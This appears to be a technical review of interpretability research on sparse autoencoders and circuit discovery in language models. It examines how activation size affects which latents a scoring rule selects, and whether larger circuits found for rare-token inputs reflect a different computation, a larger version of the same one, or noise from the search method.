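The largest activations are a clear exception. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that after normalization, massive activations become nearly the same vector for every token, so their size carries almost no information about the text. Similarly, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) notes that the largest activations in the vision model DINOv2 tend to come from background areas with little information. Size could therefore track content across ordinary activations but still be misleading for the extreme ones, which get the largest budgets under a shared threshold.

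### Autoencoders that score by direction

Naihin and Stambler tested what happens when size has less influence on the choice of latents. Their encoder replaces the inner product with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_i$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder's bias. When $a = 1$, this is an inner product up to a constant factor, and when $a = 0$, only direction matters. Training chooses $a$, either as a single value for the whole dictionary or as a separate value for each latent.

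The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B:

1. They trained standard and cosine-scored BatchTopK autoencoders on 500 million tokens, each with 65,536 latents and $k = 80$.
2. They kept the rest of the training recipe the same and trained three runs of each kind.
3. They used eight SAEBench datasets to measure how well the best single latent detects a labelled concept.

| | Standard | Cosine, one shared $a$ | Cosine, one $a$ per latent |
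| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FVE | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Learned $a$ | none | 0.258 | 0.076 on average |

With $a = 0.258$, an activation ten times as large gets scores only about 1.8 times as large, before adding the bias. The cosine-scored autoencoders were much better at probing with the same reconstruction quality and the same $k$, but the improvement was uneven across datasets. With a separate $a$ for each latent, accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 at identifying languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 at identifying programming languages. Without these two datasets, the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points instead of about 15.

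The learned values of $a$ may be low because training started from $a = 0$ and ended before $a$ had finished rising. At layer 27, the average $a$ across latents was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. Naihin and Stambler instead take the low values as evidence that size is not useful. An early version that removed size completely, using only the cosine, failed with an FVE of 0.009 because the latents' values were too small for the decoder to rebuild activations at their full size.

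### Which tokens get the latents

To see how the dictionaries differ, Naihin and Stambler matched latents that were active on the same tokens and pointed in similar directions. They found matches for 8,661 of the standard autoencoder's latents and none for the other 55,789. Of the times an unmatched latent was active, 86% were on the quarter of tokens with the largest activations. If all the active latents followed this pattern, those tokens would average 275 active latents each and the remaining tokens 15.

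The count of 328 latents mentioned earlier, compared with 122 for the cosine version, is consistent with this. The tokens with this count cannot be typical, because the mean L0 is 80, so at most about a quarter of tokens could have 328 active latents.

The cosine version's unmatched latents were also disproportionately active on large activations, with 57% of their activity on the same quarter of tokens. Activation size affects their scores much less, so part of this excess probably reflects content. This suggests that the inner product exaggerates a real difference between tokens.

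Naihin and Stambler conclude that the standard dictionary wastes most of its latents on detecting size. When they probed with only matched latents, the accuracy difference shrank to 2 points, so they attribute about 87% of the improvement to latents that only the cosine version learned.

One of their other experiments points to a different explanation. They switched a standard autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens to cosine scoring without changing its weights. Probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, close to the 0.766 of an autoencoder trained with cosine scoring. The standard dictionary must therefore already have contained directions useful for detecting the concepts. Inner-product scoring may have hidden them, because a latent whose value rises and falls with activation size is a poor detector even if its direction is right. A language model also had similar success describing latents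 from the two dictionaries and predicting when they would be active (20.1% of standard latents and 19.2% of cosine ones).

The swap is not a practical fix. It lowered FVE from 0.709 to 0.599 and mean L0 to 55, because the rest of the autoencoder had been trained for the original scores.

### An FVE of −184

Naihin and Stambler also divided tokens into quarters by activation size:

| Quarter of tokens | Standard | Cosine, one shared $a$ | Cosine, one $a$ per latent |
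| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest activations | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Second | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Third | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Largest activations | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 |

On the largest activations, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as large as the originals. Another group's autoencoder had the same problem, with an FVE of −136.

Naihin and Stambler attribute this low score to the small variance within the largest quarter. That variance is the denominator of the quarter's score, so an error that is large relative to it could still be a small part of the total, which would be consistent with an overall FVE of 0.77.

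The arithmetic makes this explanation hard to accept. Let $V$ be the overall variance and $V_4$ the variance among the largest quarter of activations. An FVE of −183.5 means a mean squared error of $184.5\,V_4$ on a quarter of the tokens, while an overall FVE of 0.77 allows a mean error of only $0.23\,V$. So

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 184.5\,V_4 \leq 0.23\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_4 \leq 0.005\,V$$

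The largest quarter of activations would have to be almost identical to one another, which is implausible for ordinary text. Also, if a reconstruction is 9.5 times as large as the original, its squared error is at least $8.5^2$, or about 72, times the original's squared size. If that were typical of a quarter of all tokens, overall FVE would be far below zero.

More likely, a few massive activations affect the score for the largest quarter but not the overall score. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) finds that fewer than one token in a thousand would dominate the squared error in Qwen3-8B, so it excludes every token whose squared norm is more than 20 times the median for its layer.

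Excluding only the first token of each text is not always enough. Delisle and Tan found that this reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, without the usual beginning-of-sequence token, it reduced the share only from 98.2% to 91.3%.

The standard autoencoder handles some large activations very badly, but −184 is probably not typical of tokens in the largest quarter. The median error within each quarter would show how common the problem is.

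### Other selectors and exceptions

If variable budgets caused the problem, it should disappear under TopK, which gives every token the same number of latents. The size of a token's activation multiplies all its inner products equally. Naihin and Stambler tested this with 50 million tokens per autoencoder. AbsTopK, in the last row, is a version of TopK that also keeps large negative values.

| Selector | Probing, inner product | Probing, cosine |
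| --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.530 | 0.648 |
| TopK | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| AbsTopK | 0.690 | 0.827 |

Cosine scoring improved probing by 11.8 points with BatchTopK and by 7.1 with TopK. Naihin and Stambler conclude that competition across the batch makes the problem worse but does not cause it. The evidence for the second claim is fairly good, because probing improved with all three selectors.

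BatchTopK may make the problem worse, but this is less certain. The inner-product TopK autoencoder had 92% dead latents and an FVE of 0.641, compared with 6% and 0.711 for the cosine one, so the two differed in much more than how they handle size. The BatchTopK result also varied between experiments with the same stated settings. The standard autoencoder scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731, and cosine scoring improved these by 11.8, 7.2 and 8.5 points. The smallest improvement, 7.2 points, is almost the same as the improvement with TopK.

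Oozeer and colleagues tried another fix for BatchTopK. They restrict each batch to a pool of high-scoring latents before applying BatchTopK, to stop rare latents from being selected just because their values are very large, a problem they call the "activation lottery". On Pythia-160M, small pools improved probing and reduced absorption but made reconstruction modestly worse.

These results do not show that the lottery was the cause. One of the better scoring rules in Oozeer and colleagues' work ranks latents by the norm of their values across the batch. It ranks a latent with a value of 100 on 5% of the inputs above one with a value of 10 on half of them, since $100^2 \times 0.05 = 500$ and $10^2 \times 0.5 = 50$, so it can keep the rare, large latents that it is supposed to remove. Oozeer and colleagues give the opposite ranking for this example.

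Cosine scoring does not help on every task. On sentiment, the version with a separate $a$ for each latent scored 0.880, below the standard autoencoder's 0.915. Naihin and Stambler suggest that size carries useful information about sentiment. The version with a shared $a$, which keeps more of the size, scored 0.924.

The advantage also disappears in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, which subtracts an activation's mean before rescaling it. For each latent in Pythia-2.8B, Naihin and Stambler compared how well the cosine and the inner product predict the effect of removing that latent. The cosine was better for all latents at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. They suggest that subtracting the mean preserves some information about size. But multiplying an activation by a constant leaves LayerNorm's output essentially unchanged too, so it remains unclear why the advantage disappears.

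These experiments could not test JumpReLU or Gated autoencoders because, with only 50 million training tokens, mean L0 stayed in the thousands instead of settling near 80. The argument about fixed thresholds suggests that JumpReLU also favours large activations, but the experiments do not show by how much.

### Holding activation size fixed

To find out what the extra latents are for, researchers would need to compare counts with a measure of content that does not come from the autoencoder, among activations of the same size. Without that control, a correlation between count and content can be misleading. Let $r_{kc}$ be the correlation between count and content, $r_{ks}$ the correlation between count and size, and $r_{cs}$ the correlation between content and size. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between count and content with size held fixed is

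$$r_{kc \cdot s} = \frac{r_{kc} - r_{ks}\,r_{cs}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ks}^2)(1 - r_{cs}^2)}}$$

With invented values of $r_{kc} = 0.5$, $r_{ks} = 0.8$ and $r_{cs} = 0.6$, the partial correlation is $0.02/0.48$, or about 0.04. A selector could therefore appear to follow content fairly well while responding almost entirely to size.

Controlling for activation size changed one of Naihin and Stambler's results. When they pooled all tokens, for 80% to 87% of latents in Qwen3-8B, the cosine predicted the effect of removing the latent better than the inner product did. Within a single quarter of activation sizes, the share fell to between 40% and 70%.

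The comparison is easiest on synthetic data, because researchers know how many features each input contains and can change the features' strengths without changing their number. For real text, they could have people or a language model rate how rich the content is at individual tokens, then compare tokens with similar activation sizes. They could also multiply an activation by a constant and run the selector again. This leaves the content the same, so any change in the count must come from size. The constant should be close to 1, since an autoencoder may behave oddly on activations unlike those in its training data.

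Ayonrinde rescaled activations to remove differences in size, and the feature counts still varied between tokens, so activation size cannot explain all the variation. Some of the variation did follow content, since the beginning-of-sequence token received a low count. For ordinary tokens, the counts from such an autoencoder still need to be compared with independent ratings of content.

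## Whether a larger circuit means a different computation

Circuit size raises the same problem as latent counts. If a method finds larger circuits for one group of inputs than for another, the model may be computing something different on those inputs or doing the same computation with more parts. The difference may also come from the search, since a model often has several overlapping ways to do a task and the search returns one of them.

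### Circuits for rare and common tokens

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities by changing the words in a task but not the task itself. The model reads five tokens, a target token, ten distracting tokens and then the first five again. It should then produce the target. Copying a rare word this way takes the same steps as copying a common one.

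They sorted tokens into four frequency bands by how often each appears in the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models. The bands were matched for word length, and a control condition drew from all four in natural proportions. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit three times per condition, using new tokens each time, which produced 75 circuits in total.

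The search method, ACDC, starts with the full model and tests its edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's signal with the value from a prompt without the repetition. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

In the four larger models, rare tokens had larger circuits. In the 410M model, circuits kept 4.9% of the edges (about 3,900) for the rarest band and 4.1% (about 3,300) for the most common band. In the 1.4B model, the figures were 3.2% and 2.5%. The 70M model showed the opposite pattern, but it often fails the task.

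These differences are small compared with the effect of the threshold. Moving it one step either shrank the 410M model's control circuit from 3,444 edges to 2,073 or grew it to 5,949. Every band had the same threshold, so the threshold alone cannot explain why rare tokens had larger circuits. But a shared threshold only sets the minimum effect an edge needs to be included, much as $\lambda$ does for latents, and does not make the circuits equally faithful.

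### Whether the circuits transfer

The circuits for different bands also contained different edges, but in the 1.4B model most of this difference was unrelated to frequency. Two circuits from different bands shared 36.6% of their combined edges on average, while two from the same band shared only 38.5%.

A better test is to try a circuit found on one band on the others. In the 1.4B model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a shared core from the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70M, this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The edges found in all five conditions recovered far less (14% in the 1.4B model) because each search drops a different set of edges.

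They also report that edges specific to one band help other bands 81% to 97% as much as they help that band. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the test seems to have added every edge outside the universal core, including edges that several bands share. In all five models, the gain from adding these edges equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit.

The averages don't show that transfer depended on direction. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare ones. Rare tokens evidently need some edges that the smaller circuits lack. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger circuits containing most of the smaller ones, which would mean that rare tokens need more of the same computation. Consistent with this, the models' predictions settled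 later for rare tokens, 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones.

The size difference did not carry over to a second task, subject-verb agreement. In the 160M model, mean circuit size rose from 92 edges for the rarest nouns to 109 for the most common. The circuits still transferred well between bands.

### Repeated searches

Running the search three times per condition showed how much circuits vary when the kind of input stays the same. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches. Yet across the models, a circuit's accuracy on the prompts from another search averaged 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own prompts. Apparently, many sets of edges work equally well, and each search finds one of them.

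Rerunning ACDC on the same agreement data changed the circuit's size from 88 to 99 edges in the 160M model and from 405 to 429 in the 1.4B model. The 11-edge change is not much smaller than the 17-edge difference between rare and common nouns. A researcher who ran one search per group could easily mistake this noise for a difference between the groups.

### A task with two mechanisms

A failure to find different computations is informative only if the tests could have detected them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model must copy a token from the prompt or give an answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, a separate ablation test confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLPs.

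In those six models, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their combined edges, compared with 79% for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule didn't help on the other. The copying circuits were also larger, with 73 to 91 edges, while the other rule's circuits had 29 to 47. The larger circuits did perform a different computation here, but the edges' failure to help on the other rule is much better evidence of that than the difference in size.

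This control is easier than the real problem because its two rules use different kinds of component, whereas two mechanisms in a pretrained model might both use attention. The main tests could also miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They don't distinguish between uses of an edge at different token positions, so they would miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions.

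Circuits did 1.6 to 2.9 points better on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the ablation method, since the advantage disappears when they replace removed signals with zeros. But using zeros reduced the three largest models to almost no accuracy, which left little room for an advantage to appear. When they used average values instead, the advantage in those models grew to between 4.8 and 6.9 points. This was not statistically significant, but a small amount of specialization is still possible.

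### What circuit size counts

Researchers can test the same circuit in two ways. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry their normal signals. In a source-level test, selecting one edge out of a component keeps all of that component's outgoing edges. If $C$ is the set of selected edges and $E$ the set of all edges, the source-level test keeps

$$\{(u,v) \in E : (u,w) \in C \text{ for some } w\}$$

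Suppose a model has 100 components with 50 outgoing edges each, or 5,000 edges in total. Circuit A takes two edges from each of 50 components, and circuit B takes all 50 edges from each of two components:

| Circuit | Selected edges | Edges kept in an edge-level test | Edges kept in a source-level test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 100 | 2,500 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A paper would report both circuits as 2% of the model. In a source-level test, though, circuit A uses half the model's edges, so its score is that of a 2,500-edge circuit. Plotting that score at 100 edges would make the circuit look far more efficient than it is. MIB avoids this mismatch by counting a whole component as all of its outgoing edges.

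Testing a circuit at the source level instead of the edge level can greatly inflate its accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, at both levels. Source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the 70M model and 85 points higher in the 1.4B model, where it was about 97%, compared with about 12% at the edge level. Source-level testing would inflate a full circuit's score less, since most of the full circuits were already accurate in edge-level tests.

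An edge-level test can give a higher score than a source-level test. Miller and colleagues tested the best-known circuit for the names task, which other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2. Those researchers had kept whole components and recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues kept only the circuit's edges, the median recovery was well over 100%, so the connections they removed must, on balance, have been weakening that preference. They recommend edge-level tests for any circuit defined by its edges.

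The number of edges a circuit needs also depends on how researchers ablate the edges outside it. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's signal with its value from another prompt changes nothing, so the circuit can omit the edge, but replacing the signal with zeros deletes the positions, so the circuit must include it. So even when researchers know the algorithm exactly, the correct circuit size is undefined until they choose an ablation method.

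### Evidence that groups of inputs differ

Other circuits also fail, as the names-task circuit did on prompts with three people. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares variants of four tasks in three models. The variants keep the task but change its complexity, syntax or subject matter. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges.

| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs |
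| --- | --- |
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one circuit does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

These results conflict less with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues than they seem to. Moving the answer from the first box to the eighth changes the structure of the prompt, while token frequency changes only the words. The measures also differ, because faithfulness here depends on how strongly the circuit prefers the right answer, whereas accuracy changes only when the circuit comes to prefer a different answer. Most of the failures here were also in one direction, like the failure of common-token circuits on rare tokens. Bayat Makou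 and colleagues explain that failure without a second mechanism.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked are the clearest evidence of different computations, but the search may have contributed to the failures. The allowance for noise came only from resampling test prompts, so it does not account for how the circuits might vary if the search were repeated. The search also used EAP-IG, a gradient-based method. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy, so keeping a fixed 5% of edges could leave out some that both variants need.

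High faithfulness on both groups of inputs doesn't prove that they share a computation. One circuit in the study, found in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of arithmetic and box questions, had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one and 55% only in the one for boxes. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms.

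To avoid such mixtures, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping prompts by which edges matter for them, then finding a circuit for each cluster. For the seven pairs, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. In four pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random splits produced the pattern in two pairs. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split.

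### Failures on single prompts

Circuits can also fail on individual prompts within a group. Miller and colleagues found that the names circuit, which was identified by hand, matched GPT-2 fairly well on average, but the middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched a million pairings of a prompt with a replacement prompt for the cases where a circuit's predictions differ most from the model's. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. For the names circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64, and many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. A circuit for comparing years had a lower maximum, 5.31, and gave the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

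The replacement prompt may cause some of these failures. For a third circuit, which completes documentation for Python functions, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt.

### Agreement when the model is wrong

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues propose separating the prompts that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. A circuit meant to explain the model should reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes. They measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group and plot both rates at every circuit size.

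GPT-2 gets fewer than 1% of their names prompts wrong, so these errors barely affect an average. With average values in place of removed signals, the results were:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement, model right | Agreement, model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
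| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The hand-found circuit chooses between two names, and it picks the right one on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong, so it is a better description of how to do the task than of how GPT-2 does it.

Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps on several MIB tasks. On a set of difficult science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma 2 2B's edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The scores over all circuit sizes, a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05, did not reflect this difference.

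Part of the gap arises because a model's wrong answers often beat the alternatives by only a small margin, so a small error in the circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, with 2% of the edges, this matching lowered agreement on right answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% on wrong ones. On the names task, the margins explained little of the gap, as the hand-found circuit still agreed with 94.9% of right answers and 14.8% of wrong ones.

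They then enlarged the hand-found circuit by adding attention heads at particular token positions. With 63 additions, agreement on new prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the rest fell by 0.41 points. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3%.

Many of the added heads' effects depended on the object in the sentence. Replacing the information they took from the object (such as "bone") with information from "snack" restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly explained errors. The heads mainly changed the signals reaching parts already in the circuit. The larger circuit therefore includes a real influence that the smaller one missed, but it still uses many of the same parts to choose a name.

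### Telling the explanations apart

To find out why one group of inputs has larger circuits, researchers could combine these tests:

1. Search each group several times with new prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. A size difference between groups is meaningful only if it clearly exceeds the variation within them.
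2. Keep the edges that most searches find, then remove any that the circuit can do without while meeting the same faithfulness standard in every group. Two edges may back each other up, so that removing either is harmless but removing both is not. Researchers should therefore retest after each removal and try several orders.
3. Test each group's circuits on the other group, keeping only the selected edges and scoring prompts that the model gets wrong separately.

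| Size after removing dispensable edges | Transfer | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About the same | Works both ways | The original size difference came from the search |
| One group's circuits are larger | Only the larger circuits work on both groups | One group needs more parts, or its circuits combine two mechanisms |
| Same or different | Fails both ways in repeated searches | The groups probably use different computations |

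In the middle case, researchers could also remove the smaller circuit's edges from the larger one and test whether the remainder still works on the larger circuit's own group. If it does, the larger circuit probably contains a second mechanism. If it fails, the two groups share at least some necessary parts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches and tested transfer, and their results are good evidence that copying rare and common tokens relies on largely the same computation. But they compared circuit sizes before removing dispensable edges, so it is still unknown how many more edges copying rare tokens actually requires.
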